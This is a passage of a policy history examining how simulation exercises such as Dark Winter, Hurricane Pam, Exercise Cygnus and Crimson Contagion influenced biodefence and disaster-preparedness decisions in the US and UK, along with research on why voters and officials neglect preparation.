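Dark Winter was John Hamre's idea. He had managed the response to Solar Sunrise and by then ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Henderson's centre designed the exercise with Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security. A terrorism institute in Oklahoma City paid for it.

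The Dark Winter exercise took place on 22 and 23 June 2001. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, count 12 players, all current or former senior government or military officials. Most of them played members of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military crises. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the CIA director, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Working journalists played the press, and about 60 observers watched.

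Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the script, covers three meetings over two weeks of an imaginary December 2002.

On 9 December in the scenario, the council met to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border, but learned that Oklahoma City had 20 confirmed cases of smallpox, with 30 more suspected there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Someone had secretly released the virus about eight days earlier. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, and Governor Keating wanted to promise each of Oklahoma's 3.5 million people a dose within 72 hours. Advisers offered three plans, all of which held back 2.5 million doses for the armed forces. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key workers would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, or 1.4 million if every state also received some immediately.

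By 15 December in the scenario, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, and 300 people had died. Under political pressure, officials had sent a million doses to each of the three original states and half a million to each of 12 others. Once the military had also received its share, 1.25 million doses remained. Hospital staff were staying at home, and a riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia had killed two people. The fictional governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma. The attorney general received a memo on when a president may use troops against civilians or impose martial law.

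By 22 December, the count had reached 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. No vaccine was left, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. The briefers projected that each round of patients would be ten times as large as the round that infected it. That came to 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February, though a note in the script calls the numbers "highly speculative". Newspapers then received anonymous letters that threatened more attacks, with anthrax, plague and smallpox, unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

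The exercise ended there without a solution, and the players probably could not have found one. O'Toole and colleagues write that the players' decisions altered the story as far as possible, but no decision could produce more vaccine in time, and the designers had set the epidemic's growth rate. According to Pitt Med, the aim was to shock influential people in Washington with a plausible scenario for which the country was unprepared.

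The players' confusion was unscripted, however, so it is fairly good evidence of how a real council would have begun. O'Toole recalled a deputy secretary of defense saying he felt very tentative for the first three-quarters of the exercise because the issues were so unfamiliar. Players who had been through similar Pentagon exercises knew little about epidemics. Federal and state leaders wanted different things and were unsure who had the authority to decide.

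### The summer of 2001

Nunn described the exercise to a House committee on 23 July. He said that it was only a test but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", according to *Dark Winter*, a web page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Accounts of Dark Winter changed as they spread. StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2001), a short item from 14 August, reported that panic and violence had killed more people than the disease. The exercise's script has smallpox killing about 800 people and mentions only a few deaths from violence.

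Nunn and Woolsey appeared before Congress again on 5 September. Nunn said that with almost no vaccine left on the sixth day, the players had to consider whether to confine whole communities to their homes and whether to use lethal force to do it. Woolsey thought the problem should be the administration's top national security priority. VOA's *Security Experts Warn* (2001) reported that the administration was then asking for about $200 million for bioterrorism programmes in the coming year.

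By 10 September, Dark Winter had led to two hearings and several briefings on Capitol Hill, but apparently to no money or orders. The 40 million doses were already on order. Pitt Med's writer recalls that relatively few people heard about the exercise that summer, and most of those who did were not very alarmed.

### Cheney sees the tapes

The attacks of 11 September, which killed nearly 3,000 people, did not involve biological weapons, but they made officials expect another attack. Vice President Dick Cheney was more worried than most. In the 1980s, he had secretly rehearsed how the government would survive a nuclear war.

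The fullest account of how Cheney learned of Dark Winter comes from the journalist Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side*, whose first chapter appears in WFAE's *Excerpt* (2008). Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, showed him a video of the exercise. Cheney then insisted that the rest of the National Security Council have a briefing on biological attack, which took place on 20 September. Pitt Med reports that Cheney saw the tapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him. The two accounts are compatible if Cheney had his own briefing as well as the council's. In both, Cheney asked for a briefing, but neither explains how Libby got the tape.

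Larsen also met Cheney and brought his own demonstration, a vial of harmless powder made to resemble weaponized anthrax. He carried it past White House security without anyone asking about it. He told the story to a reporter in early October, when he had been briefing officials almost nonstop since the attacks.

It is less clear what the government ordered as a result. Pitt Med reports that new vaccine was on order within a week of Cheney's briefing. But Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, a news agency report from early October 2001, reports only that the administration had moved delivery of the Clinton administration's 40 million doses up from 2004 to 2002 the previous week. The large new order came in late November.

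Even so, the faster timetable is the decision most plausibly due in part to the exercise. It came at about the time doctors in Florida diagnosed the first anthrax case, on 4 October, and before anyone knew that a letter was the cause. The exercise was not the only influence. KFF Health News' *Thompson Addresses U.S. Bioterrorism Vulnerability on '60 Minutes'* shows that Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, was already facing questions on national television about the vaccine shortage on 30 September. He put the stock at 15.4 million doses, while public health experts wanted about 40 million.

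### The letters

The first anthrax letters had gone to news organisations in mid-September. Letters to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, followed in October. The anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism*, bioterrorism had been a subject for narrow policy circles but was now constantly in the news, and reports of new cases overshadowed the war in Afghanistan.

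On 18 October, a day after scientists confirmed what was in Daschle's letter, a sensor at the White House gave a false alarm for poison or germs in the air. Colleagues believed that everyone who had been in the Situation Room that day, including Cheney, might have received a lethal dose. Mayer connects the officials' fear to the "gruesome" briefing they had received four weeks earlier. By 22 October, she writes, Cheney had persuaded President Bush to support a $1.6 billion biodefence programme and was arguing for vaccinating every American against smallpox.

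The organisers of Dark Winter now had a much larger audience. While the attacks were still going on, a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 107-431*) began with a presentation about the exercise, which the chair called "riveting and instructive, and very timely". Nunn, Hamre, O'Toole and Larsen testified.

As in Solar Sunrise, officials acted on a theory about the attacker that later looked wrong. The CIA thought al-Qaeda had probably sent the letters. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel reported in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in the biodefence programme that the country was about to expand. Dark Winter had not prepared anyone for that possibility, since its script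 included an FBI assessment that put the chance of a domestic group or individual being behind the smallpox attack at "virtually zero".

### What the government bought and passed

| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Order for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine | $343 million over 20 years |
| About 1 October 2001 | Delivery moved from 2004 to 2002 | |
| October 2001 | Bush asks Congress for emergency biodefence money | About $1.6 billion, including some $500 million for smallpox vaccine |
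| 28 November 2001 | Order for another 155 million doses | $428 million |
| January 2002 | Emergency money becomes law | About $3 billion for the health department's biodefence work that year, including $1.1 billion for the states |
| 12 June 2002 | Bush signs the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act | More than $4 billion authorised |
| 13 December 2002 | Bush announces the smallpox vaccination campaign | |
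| 28 January 2003 | Bush proposes Project BioShield | Almost $6 billion |
| 21 July 2004 | Bush signs the Project BioShield Act | $5.6 billion over ten years |

Civilian biodefence spending rose from roughly $500 million in fiscal 2001 to around $4 billion in fiscal 2002 and stayed at or above that level through 2004, though the totals vary with what one counts. This was a far bigger change than the Pentagon made after Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise.

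The 2002 act passed the House by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. Smallpox was only a small part of it. The act authorised the purchase of smallpox vaccine, the emergency stockpile of drugs and vaccines, and grants to help states and hospitals prepare. It also required laboratories to register dangerous germs and toxins with the government, and tightened the rules on imported food and the security of drinking water.

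Project BioShield dealt with a market failure. Companies had little reason to develop a drug for a disease that nobody had, since the only likely customer was the government, which might decide not to buy it. BioShield let the government promise to buy a product years before it was ready. The law also let regulators allow unapproved medicines in an emergency. The first large contract, in November 2004, was worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it two years later because the company had missed its deadlines.

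Vanity Fair's *Unprepared for the Worst* (2001) reported that some specialists objected to the administration's initial spending. They complained that it was putting more than a billion dollars into anthrax incidents while neglecting the country's long-term ability to detect and respond to the full range of likely germ weapons.

### The vaccination campaign

The government found it much easier to buy vaccine than to get people to take it. Cheney had proposed vaccinating everyone, but Bush chose a smaller plan in December 2002. It made vaccination compulsory for about half a million members of the armed forces and offered it to about half a million health workers, who would treat the first patients in an outbreak. A later stage was to extend the offer to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers.

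The armed forces had vaccinated about 450,000 people against smallpox by the end of May 2003. The civilian campaign wound down in June with 38,257 health workers vaccinated, less than 8% of its target. Several hospitals refused to take part because the vaccine contains a live virus that can spread to vulnerable patients, and because they doubted an attack was likely. Reports of more than 50 heart complications scared off others. Congress agreed only in April to compensate people harmed by the vaccine, when the campaign was already failing.

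The health workers had a good case. In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, Meltzer (2003) worked out when a person should accept the vaccine before any attack. If there is a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that starts with 1,000 cases in a country of 280 million, a given person's chance of being one of those cases is about 1 in 2.8 million. The Dark Winter briefing put the historical rate of serious reactions to the vaccine at 1 in 300,000, about nine times as high. This rough calculation leaves out everyone the first patients would infect, but Meltzer also concluded that the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits for an ordinary member of the public. He calculated that a health worker should accept it only if the chance of meeting an infectious patient was above 1 in 100 and the chance of such an attack was above 1 in 1,000.

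Dark Winter probably did little to bring about the smallpox vaccination campaign. By December 2002 the administration was preparing to invade Iraq and feared that Iraq had kept the smallpox virus. The compulsory half of the campaign was for troops who might go there.

### How fast does smallpox spread?

The most disputed number in the exercise was the projection's assumption that each case would cause 10 new infections. The script gave the players a historical figure of 13 to 20.

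Published models used much lower figures for transmission. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed that each patient infects three others, and called even that "notably higher than most historical averages". Meltzer and his colleagues, most of them CDC scientists, do not mention Dark Winter, but they complain that earlier estimates had appeared without details of how they were calculated. A later model, *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, treated two to five infections per patient as plausible for historic smallpox. Leach, the modeller in HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat*, started from a higher number but expected it to fall to six once health authorities had recognised the disease and responded.

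The differences grow quickly because the rate multiplies at every generation. The Dark Winter projection starts with 3,000 people infected in the attack itself and runs for three more generations, or about seven weeks:

| New infections per case | New cases in the last generation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 |
| 5 | 375,000 |
| 6 | 648,000 |
| 10 | 3,000,000 |

The organisers answer this criticism on their web page by citing European outbreaks in which a victim had the potential to infect 10 to 20 others. They argue that the disease had never reached a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as that of modern America. On this view, the average from earlier decades is too low because many of the people around each patient then were immune. A rate of 10 was also at the bottom of the organisers' range. The page now offers a different defence as well, describing the modelling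 inputs as fictional and the exercise as a teaching resource.

Each side has a point, because the rate changes during an outbreak. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, concentrates on the first round of infections because much of the spread happens before anyone recognises the disease. A patient misdiagnosed with chickenpox in a busy hospital might well infect ten people. The projection holds the rate at ten throughout, but that is much less plausible in January, after officials had closed the nation's schools, restricted travel and put every doctor on alert.

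The size of the attack matters about as much as the rate of spread, though it gets less attention. Meltzer and colleagues modeled an outbreak that began with 100 infected people. If vaccination cut transmission by a third and officials isolated a quarter of the visibly ill each day, the outbreak would end within a year after about 4,200 cases. Past outbreaks had taken a median of 2,155 doses of vaccine per case to stop, which implied a need for about 9 million doses, so they judged a stockpile of 40 million adequate. But the model assumes an unlimited supply of people to infect, so its totals rise in proportion to the number infected at the start. With Dark Winter's 3,000 initial victims, the same method gives about 126,000 cases and some 270 million doses. That figure is very uncertain, since nobody has ever fought an outbreak of that size with the methods used in past outbreaks. It does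 suggest that someone who accepted the CDC's lower rate of spread but expected a large attack could still want enough vaccine for nearly everyone.

Smallpox models from these years were based on such different assumptions that their policy implications "differed widely", according to *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*. An official in late 2001 could have found a respectable model to support almost any purchase.

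The vaccine shortage was also less severe than the players believed. Trials published in early 2002 found that the old vaccine still worked when diluted to a fifth of its strength, so 15.4 million doses could become about 77 million. That March a drug company offered the government more than 70 million further doses it had kept frozen for decades. Neither fact was public knowledge in June 2001, so the designers used the official number in good faith, but the rationing, riots and closed borders in the script all depended on that number.

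A more basic objection is that terrorists were unlikely to have smallpox. Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist at the Henry L. Stimson Center, said in the weeks after 11 September that an ability to fly airliners into buildings did not show an ability to spread disease, and that terrorists repeatedly turn to the tools they know best. Dark Winter provided no evidence against her argument, because its scenario assumed the attack.

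### Three causes in four months

The Dark Winter exercise, the hijackings and the first anthrax death all occurred between 22 June and 5 October 2001. The hijackings and the anthrax letters may have prompted the funding, while the exercise may have directed it towards smallpox, which neither the hijackings nor the letters had involved.

The dates strongly support the claim about money. After the exercise but before the hijackings, the administration was asking for about $200 million. After the hijackings, the government held high-level briefings and sped up the timetable for vaccine it had already ordered. The administration requested $1.6 billion only when people were dying of anthrax, and Congress nearly doubled that. Some of the increase would surely have happened without the letters, since Congress was voting large sums for every kind of counter-terrorism that autumn, but it is hard to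 imagine the health department getting $3 billion without them.

The claim about smallpox is weaker. Henderson had named the disease as a priority in 1998, and the government had ordered 40 million doses of vaccine nine months before the exercise. There were also good reasons to worry about smallpox apart from Dark Winter, since it spreads from person to person, unlike anthrax, and does not respond to antibiotics, unlike plague. Other governments stocked up too. Britain ordered millions of doses in the spring of 2002, although American alarm may have influenced that decision.

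Dark Winter more plausibly explains why the country had roughly 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine by 2004 rather than 40 million. Vaccinating patients' contacts was the usual way to stop smallpox, and many public health experts thought 40 million doses would be enough for that. The exercise gave officials a political reason to want more. Its players had to decide which Americans would go without vaccine, and then saw scenes of mothers pleading with riot police. A dose for every citizen would make that choice unnecessary. The anthrax letters also added pressure for more vaccine, because a frightened public wanted protection, and no document establishes how much each contributed. But Cheney had seen tapes of the exercise before the letters arrived, and in October 2001, when anthrax was in the news, he was arguing for smallpox vaccine for everyone.

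Even this account may give the exercise some credit that belongs to its organisers. Henderson went to work for the health department after the attacks, and O'Toole and Larsen briefed officials for weeks. They were policy entrepreneurs with a proposal ready when the policy window opened, and they might have persuaded officials with slides alone. The tape probably helped mainly by reaching Cheney, who was not a health official and had no reason to read a journal article about smallpox.

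Dark Winter's influence did not last. When Bush proposed BioShield in January 2003, he named anthrax, botulinum toxin, Ebola and plague, but not smallpox. By then most of the smallpox vaccine was on its way.

The exercise's main findings included several that had little to do with vaccine, such as hospitals' lack of spare capacity for a surge of patients and the difficulty federal, state and local governments would have in managing an epidemic together. The 2002 act provided grants for some of this, but a hospital has to pay for empty beds and extra nurses every year, whereas a government can buy a stockpile once and count what it has. Larsen had blamed the lack of spare beds on the country's choice of private health care, which no emergency bill was going to reverse. Ten years after he took his vial into the White House, the stockpile still held the old anthrax vaccine, and PBS's *How Prepared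 is the U.S. For a Bioterrorism Attack?* (2011) reported the journalist Wil Hylton's conclusion that the warning had not led to a robust plan.

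## Hurricane and pandemic exercises and the disasters that followed, 2004 to 2024

Nobody has released smallpox since Dark Winter, so its script cannot be compared with a real outbreak. Three later exercises were followed by disasters much like the ones they simulated. The Hurricane Pam exercise of July 2004 simulated a hurricane that flooded New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the following year. Britain's Exercise Cygnus and the American exercise Crimson Contagion simulated influenza pandemics before the COVID-19 pandemic began.

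The scenario figures in the table come from three official accounts: *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina; the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024; and the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The real death tolls are rounded official counts.

| | Hurricane Pam | Exercise Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
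|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2004 | October 2016 | August 2019 |
| Imagined event | Slow Category 3 hurricane over New Orleans | Influenza pandemic in its seventh week | New influenza virus, 47 days after the first US case |
| Imagined deaths | 67,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 | 586,000 |
| Time until the real event | 13 months | 3 years and 3 months | 5 months |
| Real deaths | About 1,400 to 1,800 | More than 230,000 in the UK by the end of 2023 | More than 1.1 million in the US by the end of 2023 |

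### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that would trap any floodwater that entered the city. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed straight for Louisiana and turned away at the last moment. The near miss prompted the state's emergency planners to consider a direct hit. In August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan, but FEMA did not respond.

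A new FEMA director visited the next spring and was surprised that no federal plan existed. In October 2001 a contractor received $97,000 to gather information, but the project then progressed only intermittently, partly because FEMA had reassigned staff to homeland security. In November 2003 the planners briefed a White House official. A Louisiana planner told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the official was astonished to find the plan still unfinished. The planners received funding in March 2004 and had to spend it by the end of September.

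Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise, but these planners had no time for that, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. FEMA thought their list of 14 topics was too expensive, and Louisiana dropped six of them, including pre-storm evacuation. Witnesses later explained that other studies had already covered evacuation.

FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a simulated hurricane with sustained winds of 120 miles an hour, up to 20 inches of rain, and a storm surge that topped the levees. In the scenario, more than a million people evacuated and the storm destroyed 500,000 to 600,000 buildings. Another 200,000 to 300,000 people needed evacuation after landfall, and hospital generators ran short of fuel. Over eight days in July, more than 300 participants worked through rescue, shelter, medical care and debris removal. Two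 weeks later, a contractor had turned their notes into a 120-page draft.

The Pam exercise produced draft plans but no numbered list of recommendations, so there is no count of how many officials carried out. The best test of its effect is what officials did about buses. Planners had known since at least 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own. A follow-up session in September 2004 fell through because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's director of response, said the turning point was the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, came back from Asia "obsessed with catastrophic events", and Tolbert told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people.

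The transport workshop finally met in late July 2005. Its participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, although one FEMA official thought the job would take 5,000 buses a day. They judged this part of the planning less than 10% done. New Orleans's emergency chief warned them that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina's landfall, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

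### Katrina and the 2006 reform act

Katrina killed far fewer people than planners had projected in Pam, probably in part because more people left beforehand than they expected. In Pam the water came over the levees, whereas in Katrina several floodwalls broke. FEMA's staff saw at once that the storm otherwise resembled the exercise, and they warned in their slides for the morning of 27 August that it would exceed Pam's projections.

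Senate investigators found that the Pam plan was partly used, although CBS News had reported that September that it was never put into effect. Copies of the draft were all over FEMA that weekend, and rescue crews used a "lily pad" method from the Pam workshops. They took stranded people to the nearest dry ground, where others were supposed to pick them up and drive them to a medical screening site. Crews saved thousands of people this way, but many then spent days without food or water because no transport came. The planners had known that the transport part of the plan was unfinished.

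The House Select Committee on Katrina called the disaster "primarily a failure of initiative", in contrast to the failure of imagination that the 9/11 Commission had identified. The Pam exercise supports that judgment, since officials had imagined the storm in great detail. It is less clear how far up the warning went. Brown told the Sun Journal (2005) he was almost sure that the Pam report had not gone to the White House. But General John Gordon, the deputy national security adviser, had reported to the White House after the 2003 briefing, so people there had heard about the danger even if they never saw the results of the exercise.

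Within two weeks of landfall, Congress approved more than $62 billion, mostly for relief, and it later paid about $14 billion for stronger levees and floodwalls. FEMA had committed roughly $1.5 million to the Pam exercise. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which became law in October 2006, kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but barred the department's secretary from stripping it of its functions. The act required FEMA's head to have experience managing emergencies, a reference to Brown, who had come to the agency from an Arabian horse association. It also let FEMA send help before a state asked for it.

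The idea of sending help without waiting for a request was in both the draft Pam plan and the National Response Plan of December 2004, where it appeared in a section on catastrophes that the department's secretary never invoked during Katrina. The idea was therefore not unique to Pam, and it became law because of Katrina.

Louisiana had cut evacuation from the Hurricane Pam exercise to save money, and it was not rehearsed until after Hurricane Katrina. FEMA (2006) described a walk-through for a mock storm called Hurricane Jasper, with procedures that started 120 hours before the winds reached the coast. When Hurricane Gustav threatened New Orleans in 2008, the authorities moved about 18,000 residents out by bus and train before it arrived. Getting people to carry out a plan, as they did here, is the hardest level of policy change to reach.

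### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Cygnus, a three-day exercise in October 2016 centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. In the scenario, an influenza pandemic was infecting up to half the population. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the overall finding that Britain's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

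In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May told a cabinet sub-committee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. According to the Inquiry, nobody at the meeting mentioned the overall finding. Those present did ask for work on keeping non-essential workers at home and on more radical ways to slow a virus. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which started work the next month, left both subjects out of its plan.

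The board was supposed to finish everything by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergencies, warned that the programme lacked resources, and by April 2018 the deadline had slipped a year. The sub-committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Scotland kept its own count and had 8 incomplete when the pandemic began. ("Incomplete" covers work that was half done as well as work that nobody had started.)

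The programme was already short of staff in 2017 and behind schedule by early 2018, months before Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, took over officials' time late that year. Many officials blamed Yellowhammer for the delay, but it was unlikely to be the main cause, given these dates. The Inquiry concluded that the programme would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The operation may also have helped in some respects. Ministers pointed out that it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains.

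The exercises had produced plenty of findings. A SARS exercise in June 2003 had already raised the issues of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes, and later exercises kept raising them. The Inquiry thought that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, was reassured to hear about Cygnus and the board dealing with it, but a board like this can reassure ministers whether or not it meets.

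Secrecy made matters worse. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents local councils did not get the report until 2020, after another organisation went to court for it. Care home companies could not learn from the report either, although one of its lessons concerned how much support hospitals would need from the social care system if they moved patients into care homes to free beds. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged some 25,000 patients to care homes.

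The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on the lessons of all the exercises. That claim is harder to support for Cygnus alone, because the exercise began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, when the virus was everywhere, so nobody practised stopping it. A government that had completed all 22 lessons would have had better plans for care homes and for handling the dead, but it would still have had no system for large-scale testing and tracing.

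### The same virus in London and Seoul

Another British exercise, Exercise Alice in February 2016, did cover containment. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 cases and about 650 contacts. The participants asked what had happened in South Korea, where a MERS outbreak the year before had killed 38 people and put about 17,000 into quarantine. They set out 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a test that laboratories could scale up, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Nobody wrote the briefing paper, and local councils first heard of Alice in 2022.

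South Korea built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast. In January 2020 it quickly found and isolated its first COVID-19 cases, while Britain had to build a mass testing system from nothing. South Korea had faced MERS in a real outbreak and Britain in a staged exercise, within about a year of each other, and only the outbreak led to a laboratory network. The comparison is imperfect, because the two countries differ in more than their experience of one outbreak, and Alice was a small exercise that its organisers did not design for a pandemic.

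In Britain, an exercise could lead to change when a real scare was recent. In March 2015, with Ebola still spreading in West Africa and three cases already treated in the UK, officials tested how hospitals would cope with several Ebola patients at once. Soon afterwards, the health service set up a programme for dangerous infections, which included four new two-bed centres for airborne diseases.

The government spent far more after COVID-19 than before it. Between 2009 and January 2020 it had committed about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic struck. It then set aside £37 billion over two years for testing and tracing. New bodies followed, including a health security agency and a centre for monitoring emergencies, both in 2021. In its 2024 report the Inquiry asked for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and for published reports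 within three months of any exercise. Markson (2025) noted in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that the government broadly agreed with the report but declined to create the independent statutory body that the Inquiry's chair cared about most. By its June 2025 progress update, the government had closed the recommendation on regular reports to the country's legislatures, but not the ones on holding exercises and publishing their lessons (UK Government, 2025).

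### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise ran from 13 to 16 August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the script, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home, and Chicago had the first American case. The script included forecasts of 110 million people ill and 7.7 million in hospital.

The exercise confirmed that HHS, which was supposed to lead the response, had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. Participants weren't sure whether the Stafford Act, the law behind most federal disaster aid, applied to a disease. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and in a pandemic it would not be able to import them. In the exercise, states closed schools at different times, which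 caused confusion.

HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. That is a much weaker charge than the one against Britain. The covering memo on the findings is dated 9 December 2019, six weeks before doctors confirmed the first American COVID-19 case. That was too little time to build a mask industry. Deciding who was in charge required no new factories, but officials still had to do it during the emergency. Congress voted its first emergency money a week before the president declared an emergency under the Stafford Act on 13 March 2020. Within a week of the declaration, FEMA had taken over coordination from HHS. In December 2022, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness.

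Like Cygnus, Crimson Contagion was restricted. HHS marked the report for people with a need to know and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request.

### Do voters punish preparation?

Democratic governments may neglect preparedness because voters do not reward it. The main evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for America's 3,141 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there over the previous three years. Their model adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county's permanent loyalties could not explain the result.

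If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimated coefficient was −0.136, compared with 0.454 for relief, and the margin of error allows for at most a very small reward. Voters also responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not to spending on clearing debris.

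Preparedness was a better use of money than relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage over the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When Healy and Malhotra included the benefits in later terms, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, the estimate rose to about $15 for each dollar. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

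The $15 figure does not obviously apply to exercises, though people often quote it in support of every kind of preparation. When Healy and Malhotra separately analyzed spending on better responses, such as training and contingency planning, they found no significant effect on damage. The savings came from measures such as flood control. However, their damage figures cover property and crops, while a plan like Pam's is meant to save lives.

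Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and they favoured hypothetical candidates who supported it. They held these views even after reading arguments for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures, which suggests that respondents weren't just giving answers that made them look good. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward prevention because they never hear about it, and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief.

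The two results are compatible because survey respondents learn about a prevention policy before giving their opinion, while a county's voters may not know that anyone reinforced a levee. If ignorance is the obstacle, holding an exercise in secret wastes one of the few occasions when preparedness might make news. The legislators' mistake also matters, because politicians who expect no reward will act the same way whether or not they are right.

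### Near misses and quiet years

Experiencing danger does not always make people careful. In experiments on near misses published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked participants, some of whom worked for NASA, to judge a manager who had cut corners on a space mission. The mission failed in one version, succeeded in another, and escaped disaster by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, although the decisions were identical. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who read that earlier storms had spared a house were less willing to insure it or to evacuate before the next storm.

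Swine flu seems to have had this effect in Britain. The 2009 pandemic was mild, and the Inquiry concluded that it gave governments a false sense of security. In Exercise Cygnus, officials who should have read the plans relied on their memories of 2009 instead.

Hurricane Georges had the opposite effect on Louisiana's planners, and a 2012 paper by the same three researchers may explain why. They varied how much a near miss revealed about the damage that had almost happened. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur became more complacent, while those who saw it as one that almost did became more cautious. The planners of 1999 had spent their first meetings working out what Georges would have done if it had kept going. A good exercise can also show people the damage a near miss could have done.

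Psychologists have also compared risks people read about with risks they experience. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered participants a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. When participants were told the odds, 36% gambled. When they had to discover the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results, 72% did. Most tried each button only about seven times. The chance of seeing no loss in seven tries is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%, so nearly half would have had no reason to think the gamble was dangerous.

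Most officials are in the position of the button pressers, since a career may be too short to include a pandemic. This evidence suggests that an exercise describing a rare disaster should make them more careful than their own quiet years would. A description may still have less effect than a disaster people have just been through. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood hit their community. Purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared television stations with the flooded one, but only by about a third as much. The effect in flooded communities faded within about a decade.

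Governments also forget past disasters. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, Ontario stockpiled about 55 million protective masks but let most of them expire before 2020. Personal experience of disasters may also affect preparedness budgets less than one might expect. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes survey research in which opposition to such spending came from misconceptions about its benefits rather than from inexperience with disasters.

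### Did the exercises improve the response anyway?

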